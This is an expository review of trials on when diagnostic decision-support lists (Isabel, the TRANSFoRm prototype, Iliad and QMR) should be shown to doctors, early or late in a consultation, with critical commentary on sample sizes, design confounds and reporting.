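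The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between 65% and 69%. The researchers had calculated that they needed 102 GPs per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 42% to 50%. By the same method, they would have needed roughly 350 per group to detect this smaller difference.

The design may also have made late suggestions look better than they would in practice. Every GP saw three patients with each complaint, so a GP in the late group who had just read a list of causes of chest pain for one patient might have remembered some of them when the next patient with chest pain appeared. The first patient's list would then have worked partly as an early list for the second. If this happened often, the true difference between early and late suggestions is larger than 1.2.

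The time allowed for reading may also have favoured early suggestions. The researchers kept the early list on the screen for at least 20 seconds to make sure that GPs read it, but the paper mentions no such minimum for the late list. GPs in the late group had already finished their work on the patient and may have only glanced at the list. Part of the difference between the groups might therefore have come from how carefully GPs read the list rather than when they saw it. Software based on the trial might help less if it left out the 20-second wait, which few GPs would welcome at the start of every appointment.

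### The Greek trial

In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015) tested whether the English result would hold in Greece, which has a different system of primary care. They translated all the materials into Greek and randomly assigned 150 Greek family physicians to the same three groups, including one with late suggestions. As in England, each physician saw the nine patients in random order and asked for further information before giving a diagnosis.

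Early suggestions also improved accuracy in Greece, with an odds ratio of 1.67 against the control group (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.31). This is higher than the English figure of 1.31, but the two intervals overlap widely and the difference could well be due to chance.

Kostopoulou and colleagues combined the two trials and got an odds ratio of 1.40 (1.13 to 1.67), which matches a weighted average of the two odds ratios. Researchers usually average the logarithms instead, because odds ratios of 2 and 0.5 represent equally strong effects in opposite directions. That method gives about 1.43, with an interval of roughly 1.18 to 1.73, so the conclusion does not depend on the method. With either figure, a GP who is right 63% of the time without a list would be right about 70% of the time with one.

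The Greek trial makes it much less likely that the English result was due to chance. The lower end of the interval was barely above 1 in the English trial, but it is well above 1 when the two trials are combined. The Greek result also shows that the benefit does not depend on something particular to English GPs or their training.

The two trials cannot show that the benefit extends to other cases, because both used the same nine simulated patients. The confidence intervals reflect variation between physicians and are little guide to how the effect would change with nine different cases. If these nine happened to have diseases that GPs readily recognise once reminded of them, early suggestions would appear helpful in any country. The trials also shared a lead researcher and a method, so they had the same strengths and weaknesses. For example, neither included patients for whom the common diagnosis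 was correct.

### The late group as a clinician-first workflow

Physicians in the late groups were following a clinician-first workflow, so the trials also provide some evidence about how that order of work performs.

Kostopoulou and colleagues report that physicians in both countries rarely changed their initial diagnosis after seeing the late list. This is more direct evidence of a weak effect than the English odds ratio of 1.10, because a late list can improve accuracy only if physicians change a wrong diagnosis to the right one, or remember something from it that helps with a later patient. But early suggestions in England added only about six correct diagnoses in every hundred. GPs in the late group could have matched that by correcting six in every hundred, which might still be described as rarely changing their diagnosis.

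The GPs' reluctance has several possible explanations. They may have interpreted the findings to fit the diagnosis they already favoured, as GPs did in the experiments on information distortion, so that the alternatives on the list no longer looked plausible. They may have considered the right disease earlier and rejected it. Or they may have felt finished with the patient. The trials do not distinguish between these explanations.

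In the trials, GPs who had already committed themselves to a diagnosis seemed to make little use of the computer's list when it contained the right one, which is a possible drawback of the clinician-first workflow. The trials could not measure the benefit that advocates expect, protection from bad advice, because no GP was shown a confident recommendation of the wrong disease. Each list included many wrong diagnoses, but it always included the right one too, and the random order meant that none appeared more likely than the others. A GP who rarely changes an answer after seeing a correct suggestion might also be slow to change it after seeing an incorrect one, when that reluctance would be useful.

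### A reply from Isabel's maker

Maude (2015), the founder and chief executive of Isabel Healthcare, which makes Isabel, responded to the English trial in a letter to the *British Journal of General Practice*. Maude welcomed the trial but disputed what it implied about programs that doctors consult by choice. Maude had a commercial interest in the matter. Kostopoulou and colleagues declared no competing interests, although they were by then developing their own tool based on early suggestions.

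Maude blamed the low use of Isabel in the English hospital study partly on poor access to computers, but more on senior doctors who did not expect their juniors to use such programs. Maude wrote that doctors use Isabel in about 10% of cases in hospitals where it is easy to access and senior doctors encourage it. That is little more than the 8.6% of eligible children for whom junior doctors in the study tried to open it, so the objection to support that doctors must request still applies.

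Maude also reported that users said they had changed their working diagnosis in 17% of cases after consulting Isabel. This seems to contradict the trials, in which physicians rarely changed theirs. The figure is self-reported and comes from a poster on the company's website, and a changed diagnosis is not necessarily a better one. But both findings may be true, because doctors who choose to open Isabel are often unsure, whereas GPs in the trials saw a late list for every patient.

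The letter also mentions two randomised studies of Isabel at American medical schools. It cites posters on the company's website for both, and one study involved first-year medical students, who have far less of a settled view to overcome than a practising GP.

The trial used nine cases, with three reasons for encounter between them. Maude mistakenly described it as based on three cases with one clinical feature each, but the underlying criticism is fair. Every patient in the trial arrived with a single complaint, which made it easy to prepare a suitable list in advance. A real patient may mention chest pain, tiredness and a cough together. The GP would then have to choose one as the reason for encounter, or the program would have to handle several at once. A list based on tiredness alone might leave out a disease that a list based on chest pain would include.

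Maude suggested that patients use a symptom checker, a program that asks them about their symptoms, and give the results to the doctor at the start of the consultation. The doctor would get early suggestions without typing anything, and the suggestions could draw on all the patient's symptoms. Neither trial tested this, as their lists of suggestions came from the patient's record and one complaint, and two GPs checked each list before any participant saw it. Kostopoulou and colleagues had begun to test a different approach in consultations with actors, using a prototype that runs inside the GP's electronic record system.

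## Consultations with actors playing patients

In the online trials, GPs did not meet patients. To find out whether early suggestions would also help in face-to-face consultations, several of the same researchers built working software to provide them and had GPs use it with actors playing patients.

### The TRANSFoRm prototype

The software came out of TRANSFoRm, a European project that ran from 2010 to 2015. *Translational Medicine and Patient Safety in Europe* (Delaney, Curcin and colleagues, 2015) describes a collaboration of 21 organisations with a wider aim, which was to use the records doctors keep in ordinary care for research as well, and to bring the results back to doctors as they work. The diagnostic tool was one of three demonstrations, alongside a genetic study of diabetes and a trial of treatments for acid reflux.

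The prototype ran alongside Vision, a commercial record system, and covered the same three complaints as the online trials: chest pain, abdominal pain and breathlessness. The GP clicked an icon in Vision to open a window over the patient's record, then entered the reason for encounter. The prototype then listed possible diagnoses suited to the patient's age, sex and risk factors. The researchers had argued that doctors should not have to recognise that they need help. The icon departed slightly from that principle, because a confident GP in a busy clinic might never click it.

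The list stayed on the right of the screen, while the findings the GP entered built up on the left. The GP could type the first letters of a symptom into a search box, so that "vo" brought up "vomiting" for a patient with abdominal pain. Or the GP could click on a diagnosis to see a checklist of its symptoms and signs, and mark each one as present or absent. The software stored each finding as a code, a standard term that a computer can recognise, and copied everything into the patient's record at the end.

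The list showed common diseases first (more than 50 new cases per 100,000 people a year), then uncommon ones (10 to 50), then rare ones (fewer than 10). Within each of these three bands, the order was initially random. Each time the GP marked a finding as present, every diagnosis associated with it gained a point, and those with the most points moved to the top of their band.

This is a crude way to weigh evidence. Every finding counted the same, however strongly it pointed to a disease, and marking a finding as absent took no points away. Diagnoses also never moved between bands, so a rare disease that matched ten findings still ranked below a common one that matched none.

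The incidence rates came from published figures, and the researchers searched the medical literature for the findings that go with each diagnosis. For each simulated patient, two academic GPs wrote a list of diagnoses, the researchers added suggestions from DXplain and Isabel, and a third GP checked the result. The final lists contained 16 to 22 diagnoses. The study therefore tested well-prepared lists, as the online trials had.

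TRANSFoRm also intended to draw on GPs' own records. In *Evidence-based rules from family practice to inform family practice*, Soler, Corrigan and colleagues (2015) used data from 393,169 first consultations about new problems in the Netherlands and Malta. They calculated likelihood ratios, which express how much more common a complaint is among patients with a disease than among those without it. Multiplying the odds of the disease by this ratio gives the odds after the patient mentions the complaint. For example, if a disease affects one patient in 50, a complaint with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the probability from 2% to about 14%.

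In both countries, painful urination, frequent urination and blood in the urine all had ratios above 8 for a simple urinary infection. But the 55,821 Maltese consultations yielded no reliable predictor of kidney infection, which is rarer. This is a problem for diagnostic support, because the diseases GPs most need reminding of tend to be uncommon, so records contain the fewest examples of them.

### Twelve patients in a simulated surgery

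In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) tested the prototype with 34 GPs from Greater London who already knew Vision. They furnished a room at King's College London as a consulting room and booked appointments every ten minutes. The GPs took a history from an actor, who also told them the findings of any physical examination they wanted to do. At the end, the GPs received the results of any routine tests they had ordered, then recorded a working diagnosis, any alternatives, how certain they were and what they planned to do.

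Of the 12 cases, ten came from the think-aloud study of possible cancers and the English online trial, and the researchers wrote two straightforward ones to make the mix more like ordinary practice. Each GP used Vision alone for six patients and, on another day, Vision with the prototype for six different patients, giving 204 consultations of each kind.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Effect of the tool (95% confidence interval) |
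|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working diagnosis | 49.5% | 58.3% | Odds ratio 1.41 (1.13 to 1.77) |
| Correct diagnosis given first or as an alternative | 58.8% | 67.6% | Odds ratio 1.50 (1.14 to 1.99) |
| Appropriate plan | 59.3% | 66.2% | Odds ratio 1.34 (1.01 to 1.78) |
| Certainty (0 to 10) | 7.61 | 8.01 | +0.39 (0.12 to 0.67) |
| Findings coded | 1.64 | 12.35 | +10.71 (9.06 to 12.35) |
| Tests ordered | 2.51 | 2.83 | +0.33 (−0.54 to 1.20) |
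| Length in minutes | 13.73 | 14.42 | +0.69 (−0.28 to 1.67) |
| Actors' satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 3.26 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) |

With the tool, GPs made 18 more correct diagnoses, or about one more for every two GPs. The odds ratio of 1.41 is almost the same as the 1.40 from the two online trials combined.

The net improvement came entirely from GPs putting the correct disease first more often, not from their listing more possibilities. The correct disease was among the GP's alternatives, but was not the working diagnosis, in 19 consultations without the tool and 19 with it. GPs still did not mention the correct disease at all in 66 of the 204 aided consultations.

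Plans also improved, which readers of the English trial could only infer. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's P value of below 0.004 implies, because the confidence interval almost reaches 1 and the test statistic of 2.06 corresponds to a P value of about 0.04.

The certainty ratings support the earlier point that doctors do not know when they need advice. Without the tool, GPs rated their certainty at 7.6 out of 10 on average, but half of their working diagnoses were wrong.

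Consultation length and the number of tests did not change measurably, but the study was too small to rule out changes that would matter to a GP. The interval for length includes increases of up to 1.67 minutes per patient. That much extra time would be hard to fit into a ten-minute appointment, particularly as the average consultation without the tool already overran by almost four minutes.

### The unaided session always came first

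All 34 GPs had their unaided session first and used the tool an average of 11 days later. Kostopoulou and colleagues chose this order so that experience with the tool could not affect the unaided consultations. But anything else that made GPs better in the second session would look like a benefit of the tool.

Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers had divided the 12 cases into two sets of similar difficulty, on which GPs in earlier studies had averaged 54% and 52% accuracy. Each case came up equally often with and without the tool.

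The effect of practice is harder to rule out. By the second session, the GPs knew the room, the timetable and the way the actors answered. They may also have realised that many of the patients had something serious, since nine GPs remarked that they wouldn't expect to see so many such cases in one session. After the first session, the researchers had also asked them which of that day's patients a diagnostic tool might have helped with, so they had a reason to think again about the cases they had found difficult.

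To test for practice, the researchers checked whether accuracy rose from the first patient to the sixth within each session. It did not rise significantly, and they concluded that the tool alone caused the improvement. The check was too imprecise to support that conclusion, since the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by a factor of 1.10 with each further patient in the first session (0.94 to 1.28) and 1.13 in the second (0.96 to 1.32). Roughly combining the two gives 1.11, with an interval from just under 1.00 to about 1.25.

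A factor of 1.10 per patient would be a large practice effect, making the odds of a correct diagnosis 1.6 times as high for the sixth patient as for the first. If GPs had kept all of that improvement and gone on learning at the same rate, practice alone could have produced more than the tool's odds ratio of 1.41. But they may well have kept little of it, or there may have been no practice effect at all. A comparison group with two unaided sessions would have shown how much GPs improved without the tool.

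The online trials avoided this problem by assigning GPs to groups at random. Their similar result makes it more likely that the tool contributed to the result here, but this support is only partly independent because most of the cases were the same.

### What the GPs wrote down

The consultations also produced 408 sets of notes. Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021) used them in *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* to examine whether GPs mainly record what fits the diagnosis they have reached. In the unaided session, about three-quarters of the GPs recorded information only at the end of the consultation.

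Each actor had a script with 34 to 56 pieces of information. Five GPs who had not taken part in the simulation judged which items a GP might reasonably ask about in relation to each diagnosis. An item counted as related to a diagnosis if at least three of the five agreed. The researchers then calculated the share of each participant's notes that related to that participant's final diagnosis, whether or not it was correct.

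Most of the items GPs recorded related to their final diagnosis, but the share was lower with the tool (63%) than without it (71%). GPs wrote more with the tool, an average of 15.7 items per consultation compared with 12.2. Items related to the final diagnosis rose from 8.4 to 9.6, while other items rose from about 3.8 to 6.1.

The researchers took this as a sign that the list had led GPs to explore more possibilities. That may be right, but the notes cannot confirm it because they do not record what GPs asked. A GP without the tool might have asked about weight loss, heard that there was none and not written it down, whereas the tool made it easy to tick a box. The measure could also have exaggerated the change, because it treated anything outside the actor's script as unrelated to the diagnosis, and the tool's checklists may have prompted GPs to record more of these items.

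Information could also count as "related" to cancer when it was evidence against cancer, such as the absence of weight loss. The notes therefore do not measure information distortion.

The result matters for TRANSFoRm's plan to learn from GPs' records. If GPs tend to record a symptom when it fits their diagnosis and omit it otherwise, the symptom will look like a better predictor in the records than it is. Software that learned from those records would then present GPs' own assumptions to them as evidence. Soler and colleagues had partly avoided this by analysing only patients' reasons for encounter, not the symptoms that doctors elicited later.

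### What GPs and actors thought of the tool

*The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation* (Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou, 2017) reports interviews in which eight GPs said the tool had helped with every patient and 17 said it had helped with some. Four were unsure and five found it no help. These GPs had volunteered to spend two long sessions testing the software, so GPs in general might be less receptive to it.

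Sixteen GPs said the system had reminded them of questions to ask, and ten said it had made them consider more diagnoses. One of the unconvinced GPs already had a working diagnosis when the early list appeared: "The system had 20 items, I had about 5 in my head."

Another GP thought the tool helped only in uncertain cases, and gave a urinary tract infection as an example of a straightforward one. That patient may not have had a urinary tract infection, since most of the actors' cases came from earlier studies, and in the online trials it was the tempting wrong diagnosis for the patient with appendicitis. GPs may be no better at judging when the tool helped than at judging when they need it.

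Half of the GPs said that the tool had changed how they consulted, mainly because they had to enter findings while the patient was talking. One said they would otherwise have asked more open questions and fewer closed ones. This drawback is to be expected if Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig are right about letting the patient lead, and the online trials could not have revealed it. However, the evidence that questioning changed comes only from the GPs' own accounts, because the researchers did not report how many open and closed questions GPs asked.

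Thirteen GPs felt that the tool slowed them down, mostly because they had to find the right code for each symptom. They were probably right, since their consultations averaged 15.5 minutes with the tool and 13.5 without. Given the overall average, the other 21 GPs must have taken about the same time in both sessions.

In 30 of the 204 aided consultations, the actors commented that the GP was looking at the computer, compared with six of the unaided ones. One wrote, "The technology was in the way of his communication with me." Yet their satisfaction ratings did not change. The actors were experienced at rating doctors, but they were not ill or worried, and real patients might mind a distracted GP more.

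### The list or the checklists

The study had no group that received suggestions late, so it provides no direct comparison of early and late lists. It also doesn't isolate the effect of an early list. In the online trials, GPs in the early group received only a list. In this study, they also had a ranking that changed as they entered findings, a checklist for every diagnosis and a reason to record findings during the consultation. The list stayed on the screen throughout, so a GP could have consulted it shortly before deciding.

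The checklists may have mattered a good deal. All but three GPs opened at least one, and when GPs mentioned features they had found useful, eight named the checklists and four the initial list, though these are small numbers from open-ended interviews. The experiments on GPs' reasoning had found that a doctor can think of the right disease and still reject it. A checklist helps with that problem more than a disease name alone because it gives the GP the questions that would distinguish the disease from the competing diagnosis.

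### Whether GPs ever used it with real patients

Kostopoulou and colleagues described the simulation as the final step before large clinical trials, but the prototype does not appear to have reached them. They wrote that its knowledge base was still too limited for use in real life. Two years earlier, Delaney and colleagues had written that extending the prototype beyond three complaints would take another project.

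*Requirements and validation of a prototype learning health system for clinical diagnosis* (Corrigan and colleagues, 2017) lists obstacles besides money and data: it is unsettled who is legally responsible for diagnostic evidence that a computer has derived from records, doctors' trust is hard to win, and standard clinical codes are limited in what they can express.

The 2021 analysis of the GPs' notes still called the tool a prototype. *Learning health systems in primary care*, a review from the same year, reports that another TRANSFoRm product, software for recruiting patients to clinical trials and collecting their data, was by then going into use in the United Kingdom. The review describes only the aim of the diagnostic tool.

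## A Canadian experiment comparing early and late use of one program

The study with actors had no late group, and the English trial was too small to show that early suggestions were better than late ones. A Canadian experiment compared the two directly and found a slight advantage for late use. In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 190 people to use Isabel at either the start or the end of a case. They recruited 67 medical students, 62 residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) and 61 practising doctors through six medical schools. The doctors worked in emergency medicine or internal medicine, the hospital specialty for adult illness, rather than in general practice.

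### Three lists for every patient

Each participant worked through 16 written cases based on real patients. The researchers took them from an older evaluation of the programs Iliad and QMR, choosing the eight that doctors in that study had found easiest and the eight hardest.

A case opened with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, for example a 32-year-old man with double vision and difficulty swallowing. The participant listed as many possible diagnoses as seemed relevant, with the most likely first.

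The 99 people in the early group then entered the patient's details into Isabel, looked at its suggestions and revised their lists. After that they read the rest of the case, including the full history and examination, and revised their lists again. The 91 people in the late group read the rest of the case first and revised their lists without help. They then used Isabel and made a final revision. Nobody could go back to Isabel later in the case.

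Even the early group in Canada wrote down their own ideas before seeing the computer's, whereas GPs in the English early group saw the suggestions before recording anything. By comparison, both Canadian groups followed a clinician-first workflow, although the early group had very little information when they made their first list, and they committed to several diagnoses rather than one.

The researchers scored a list 1 if it included the correct diagnosis anywhere and 0 if it did not. They also tried two stricter scores, one that accounted for how high the correct diagnosis ranked and one that counted only the first seven diagnoses. They report that both led to the same conclusions.

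### What Isabel added at each point

| List | Early group: diagnoses listed | Early group: correct one included | Late group: diagnoses listed | Late group: correct one included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.64 (complaint only) | 12% | 5.05 (complaint only) | 11% |
| Second | 7.96 (after Isabel) | 19% | 5.30 (after the full case) | 21% |
| Third | 7.06 (after the full case) | 25% | 6.19 (after Isabel) | 30% |

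Isabel helped whether it was used early or late. Early use immediately added 2.32 diagnoses to the average list and raised the share of lists with the correct diagnosis by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 9). Late use added 0.89 diagnoses and raised that share by 9 points (7 to 10).

Early and late use produced similar immediate gains in accuracy, but the correct diagnosis appeared on 30% of the late group's final lists and 25% of the early group's. The difference of 5 points (1 to 8) had a P value of 0.006, just below the threshold of 0.008 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple comparisons. The paper's abstract could leave a reader thinking that early use did nothing for accuracy, because it says that early use increased the number of diagnoses "whereas" late use made the correct one more likely to appear.

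The claim that early use produces longer lists also needs qualification. The early group's final lists were longer by 0.87 diagnoses, but their first lists, written before anyone had seen Isabel, were already longer by 0.59. Between the first list and the last, the early group added 1.42 diagnoses and the late group 1.14. Early use lengthened the list considerably at first, but participants dropped many of the extra diagnoses after reading the full case. This is how a broad early list should work, if they dropped the right ones.

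The researchers' predictions add little weight to the result. According to the paper, they expected early use to lengthen lists with little effect on accuracy, and late use to do the reverse. But in the study's entry in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis* (2020), they expected the opposite, that early use would bring the largest improvements. They submitted that entry in November 2020, more than four months after data collection ended. The entry also lists the number of diagnoses as a secondary outcome, whereas the paper treats it as one of two main outcomes.

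### How much of the early gain lasted

The early group gained 7 points before they had read the full case. They might have thought of some of Isabel's suggested diagnoses anyway once they saw the rest of the findings. Measuring the lasting benefit requires comparing their final lists with those of people who had read the full case without Isabel. The late group's second lists allow that comparison, but the researchers did not make it.

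| Correct diagnosis included | Full case, no Isabel | Isabel early, then full case | Full case, then Isabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practising doctors | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Everyone | 21% | 25% | 30% |

Overall, early use raised participants' figure by about 4 points compared with no use. If this comparison is about as uncertain as the one between the final lists, the interval runs from roughly 0 to 8 points. Students received nearly all of the benefit. Practising doctors who had used Isabel early did no better in the end than those who had not yet used it, while late use raised their figure by 5 points.

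The experiment had only about 30 practising doctors in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from early use. The gain from late use may also be overestimated, because no group reviewed its list a second time without Isabel. As Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge, some of the improvement could have come from having another chance to think. Even so, these figures offer little support for giving experienced doctors early suggestions, at least from a program given only the complaint.

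### Why the English result was different

In England, early suggestions raised accuracy by six percentage points, while late ones made no measurable difference. The two experiments differed in many ways besides the country, so neither result disproves the other.

One difference is that early users in Canada could enter only the age, sex and complaint into Isabel, while late users could enter any symptom in the case. Late users also spent longer on the program, 189 seconds per case against 89. The late group's advantage may therefore reflect better suggestions, and more time spent on them, rather than any benefit of waiting. Weaker suggestions are to some extent a real drawback of early use, since there is always less information at the start. But the English lists also drew on the patient's record, and every one contained the correct diagnosis. The Canadian researchers confirmed that each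 correct diagnosis was somewhere in Isabel's database, but the paper doesn't report how often Isabel suggested it.

Participants in the Canadian experiment also could not ask questions. They all received the same history and examination findings regardless of which diagnoses they were considering, so an early suggestion could change how they interpreted the findings but not which findings they obtained. This removed one of the main ways an early list might help.

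Differences in scoring may explain why late suggestions did better in Canada than in England. GPs in the English trial had to name a single most likely diagnosis, so a GP who read the late list and began to suspect ovarian cancer, but kept "irritable bowel syndrome" as the answer, would have scored nothing. In Canada, adding ovarian cancer at the bottom of the list would have earned full credit. Sibbald and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that their participants were refining a list and had never settled on one diagnosis. Adding another possibility is presumably easier than giving up a preferred diagnosis.

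The patients also differed, with everyday complaints in the English study and puzzles for hospital specialists in the Canadian one. Across the two groups, the final lists included the correct diagnosis in 44% of the easy cases and only 12% of the hard ones. A second source of ideas can help a lot at the end when doctors are this far from the answer after reading everything, whereas a GP who misses appendicitis may only have needed a reminder at the beginning.

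### Iliad and QMR

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999), which supplied the cases for the Canadian experiment, had already shown that late advice can help somewhat. The researchers recruited 216 people at three American academic medical centres, with equal numbers of senior doctors, residents and final-year students. Each participant wrote a ranked list of diagnoses for nine of 36 difficult cases, before and after using one of the programs. A list counted as correct by the same rule as in the Canadian experiment.

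Kostopoulou and colleagues gave a rise from 46.4% to 50.8%, but those figures leave out the students. With the students included, the share of correct lists rose from 39.5% to 45.4%. Students gained about 9 points, roughly twice as much as the doctors. QMR helped more than Iliad.

These averages combine gains and losses. In 232 cases the right diagnosis appeared on the list only after the consultation, but in 117 others it was there before the consultation and missing afterwards. Participants who already had the right diagnosis on their list dropped it 15% of the time.

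Some may have dropped it only because they could list no more than six diagnoses. Others may have found the computer's ideas more convincing than their own. If so, writing down their own judgement first did not protect them from bad advice as fully as advocates of that order hope. Losses on this scale are not inevitable, though. When Ramnarayan and colleagues tested Isabel on simulated paediatric cases, participants added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 12.5% of cases after seeing the suggestions and deleted none.

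Friedman and colleagues also had no comparison group, so part of the net gain could have come from participants reconsidering their diagnoses. The older programs were also far slower. Sibbald and colleagues put the time for such systems at 22 to 240 minutes, compared with one and a half to three minutes for Isabel. Isabel is fast enough that a doctor could realistically consult it during a visit, at whichever point turns out to be best.

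### Listing the right diagnosis and choosing it

Sibbald and colleagues concluded that late use helps clinicians to "carefully decide among alternatives", but their participants never had to choose among the diagnoses they listed. They could put the correct disease fifth on a list of six and still score full marks. The benefit to a patient would depend on what the doctor did next. A doctor who lists a blood clot in the lung may well find it by ordering a scan, but listing it doesn't help a patient who is then sent home.

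Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, measured both steps. They gave 90 German medical students six simulated patients with breathlessness, played on video by an actor, and let the students choose from 30 tests. Some students worked without help. Others had to write down every diagnosis they considered and then name one. At the start, some of this second group also received a printed list of 17 causes of breathlessness, which included the correct diagnosis for half of the patients.

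| Help given | Wrote down the correct diagnosis | Chose it in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | (no list required) | 49% |
| Instruction to write down diagnoses | 69% | 53% |
| Instruction and a list with the correct diagnosis | 89% | 75% |
| Instruction and a list without it | 66% | 43% |

Students whose list from Isabel contained the correct diagnosis wrote it down 20 points more often than students who had only the instruction, and chose it as their final diagnosis 22 points more often. So getting more students to write down the correct diagnosis can lead more of them to choose it. But in at least 14% of the cases where the list contained the answer, students wrote it down and then chose something else. The instruction alone made no significant difference to students' choices, which gives some reason to think that the gains with Isabel didn't come only from reconsidering the case.

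The participants were students working on fairly typical cases, and they had the list from the outset. A late list might help doctors write down the correct diagnosis more than it helps them choose it, because by then they already have a favourite. That would fit both the gain in Canada and the lack of a clear gain in England, but no experiment has measured both outcomes in early and late users. In the consultations with actors, GPs had an early list and improved by putting the right disease first more often.

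A better list of possible diagnoses in an experiment does not guarantee a benefit to patients. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, later found no such benefit when Swiss emergency doctors used Isabel after taking the history and examining the patient.

### Emergency doctors disagreed about the order

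Several of the Canadian researchers later asked doctors when they would want Isabel's suggestions. In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* (Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues, 2022), a research associate spent the last hour of a shift with each of 13 emergency doctors who were making quick first assessments of arriving patients. The associate entered the nurse's notes into Isabel and showed the doctor the suggestions before the doctor met the patient.

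The doctors held strong and opposing views about the timing of suggestions. Some feared that suggestions at the start would cloud or anchor their judgement, and one wanted them only after seeing the patient, "to jog my memory". Others valued early suggestions as a way to avoid tunnel vision. Both groups said they were trying to reduce bias. All 13 said, in effect, that Isabel might help other people, but that they found it hard to imagine making a mistake it would correct.

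## Experiments on how early suggestions change reasoning

GPs diagnosed more accurately with an early list of suggested diagnoses in both the online trials and the consultations with actors, but these studies did not show how the list helped. Kourtidis and colleagues, including two researchers from those studies, ran three online experiments to find out.

The researchers suspected that a first diagnosis feels right to a GP, and that a GP who feels sure stops looking for anything else. They predicted that a list of alternatives would make GPs less certain of their first diagnosis, so that they would gather more information, interpret it more evenly and change their diagnosis more often. They cited research in which doctors thought a diagnosis less likely when they saw the alternatives by name than when they saw only the category "other".

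All three experiments followed the same order. A GP read a short description of a patient, wrote down a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. In some cases, the GP then saw a list of possible diagnoses. After receiving more information, the GP rated the first diagnosis again and gave a final one.

### A small and uncertain fall in certainty

In the first experiment, 194 GPs each diagnosed one patient with chest pain and one with breathlessness. They saw a list of possible diagnoses for only one of the two, and the researchers varied which patient had the list and whether that patient came first. The lists contained 18 and 23 diagnoses in alphabetical order, and GPs had to wait at least ten seconds before moving on. They then read further findings, which fitted the diagnosis that the opening description suggested but also others.

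GPs' certainty about their first diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with a list and 0.72 without one. With a list, they changed or added to their diagnosis for 50% of patients, compared with 47% without one. Both differences were in the predicted direction, but neither was statistically significant. GPs ordered about three tests per patient either way.

These results are only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The odds ratio for changing the diagnosis was 1.20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.80. The list could therefore have raised the share of changed diagnoses from 47% to about 61%, or lowered it to 41%. The study could easily have missed an effect as small as the gain in accuracy in the English trial.

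The list may also have affected the patients for whom GPs had no list. GPs who had the list for their first patient changed their diagnoses more often, and lost more certainty over the two patients (an average of 1.09 points), than GPs who had it for their second (0.63). The researchers suspected that GPs who had just read some 20 alternatives for one patient went on looking for alternatives for the next. This would have made the list's effect look smaller than it was.

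For the breathless patient alone, the list reduced certainty by a significant further 0.41 points (0.09 to 0.73). For the patient with chest pain, the further reduction was 0.16 points and not significant. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the list worked better in one case than in the other. Kourtidis's doctoral thesis on the same experiments, *Influences of a diagnostic decision aid on clinical reasoning*, reported a significant effect on certainty in this first study, but the published paper found one only for the breathless patient.

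### Findings looked more supportive after a list

For the second experiment, the researchers cut the lists to 12 diagnoses and wrote opening descriptions that pointed more strongly to a single disease. The conference poster *Presenting diagnostic alternatives early in the diagnostic process to reduce cognitive biases* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2021) gives an example: David H., aged 51, has had chest pain for a week, and it began when he lifted a washing machine while helping his daughter move house.

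In this experiment, 248 GPs were each given two cases, one of chest pain and one of constipation. Each case had two versions, one suggesting a harmless condition (musculoskeletal pain or irritable bowel syndrome) and one suggesting a serious condition (angina or bowel cancer). After writing a diagnosis, GPs could ask for up to seven further findings, stopping whenever they liked. These findings were the same in both versions and were meant to favour neither disease. For instance, the patient with chest pain has a normal heart tracing, and his pain is not very intense but makes him want to stop what he is doing. GPs rated from 0 to 10 how well each finding supported their first diagnosis.

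The list again made little difference to most outcomes. GPs asked for an average of 4.37 findings with it and 4.16 without. Their certainty rose by about 0.4 points in both cases, and they changed their diagnosis for 15% of patients with the list and 19% without. The only significant difference, which went against the prediction, was that GPs rated the findings as more supportive of their first diagnosis when they had seen a list (an average of 5.82, compared with 5.46 without one).

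Kourtidis and colleagues thought the list might have reassured GPs instead of making them doubt their own diagnoses. Most GPs would have found theirs among the 12 suggestions and could have taken this as a sign that it was right.

There are other possible reasons for the higher ratings. The researchers always gave GPs the list with their second patient, to prevent the carry-over seen before, so ratings may have risen simply because GPs were getting used to the task. GPs also chose which findings to see, so the two averages do not cover the same findings. The P value of 0.013 would narrowly miss 0.01, the usual stricter threshold for an experiment that tests five outcomes.

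Unlike the earlier experiments on information distortion, this one had no baseline ratings to compare with, so a high rating also does not necessarily show bias. GPs without a list rated the findings about constipation 7.29 on average when they had diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and 3.16 when they had diagnosed bowel cancer. One of those findings was that the patient had no blood in the stool, which a GP could reasonably think fits irritable bowel syndrome better than cancer.

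### Taking the GP's own diagnosis off the list

The third experiment tested whether GPs were using the list to confirm what they already thought. The researchers removed the most likely diagnosis for each patient and asked GPs to "also consider" the rest. A GP who had diagnosed David with a strained muscle would see only alternatives.

The researchers recruited a new sample of 248 GPs, who each saw one of the patients from the second experiment, always with the shortened list. They compared these GPs with those from the second experiment, using only cases in which the GP's first diagnosis was the most likely one.

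| | No list | List with the likeliest diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 200 | 191 | 190 |
| Findings requested | 4.12 | 4.38 | 4.42 |
| Support for the first diagnosis (0 to 10) | 5.50 | 5.90 | 5.57 |
| Rise in certainty | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Changed the diagnosis | 18.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
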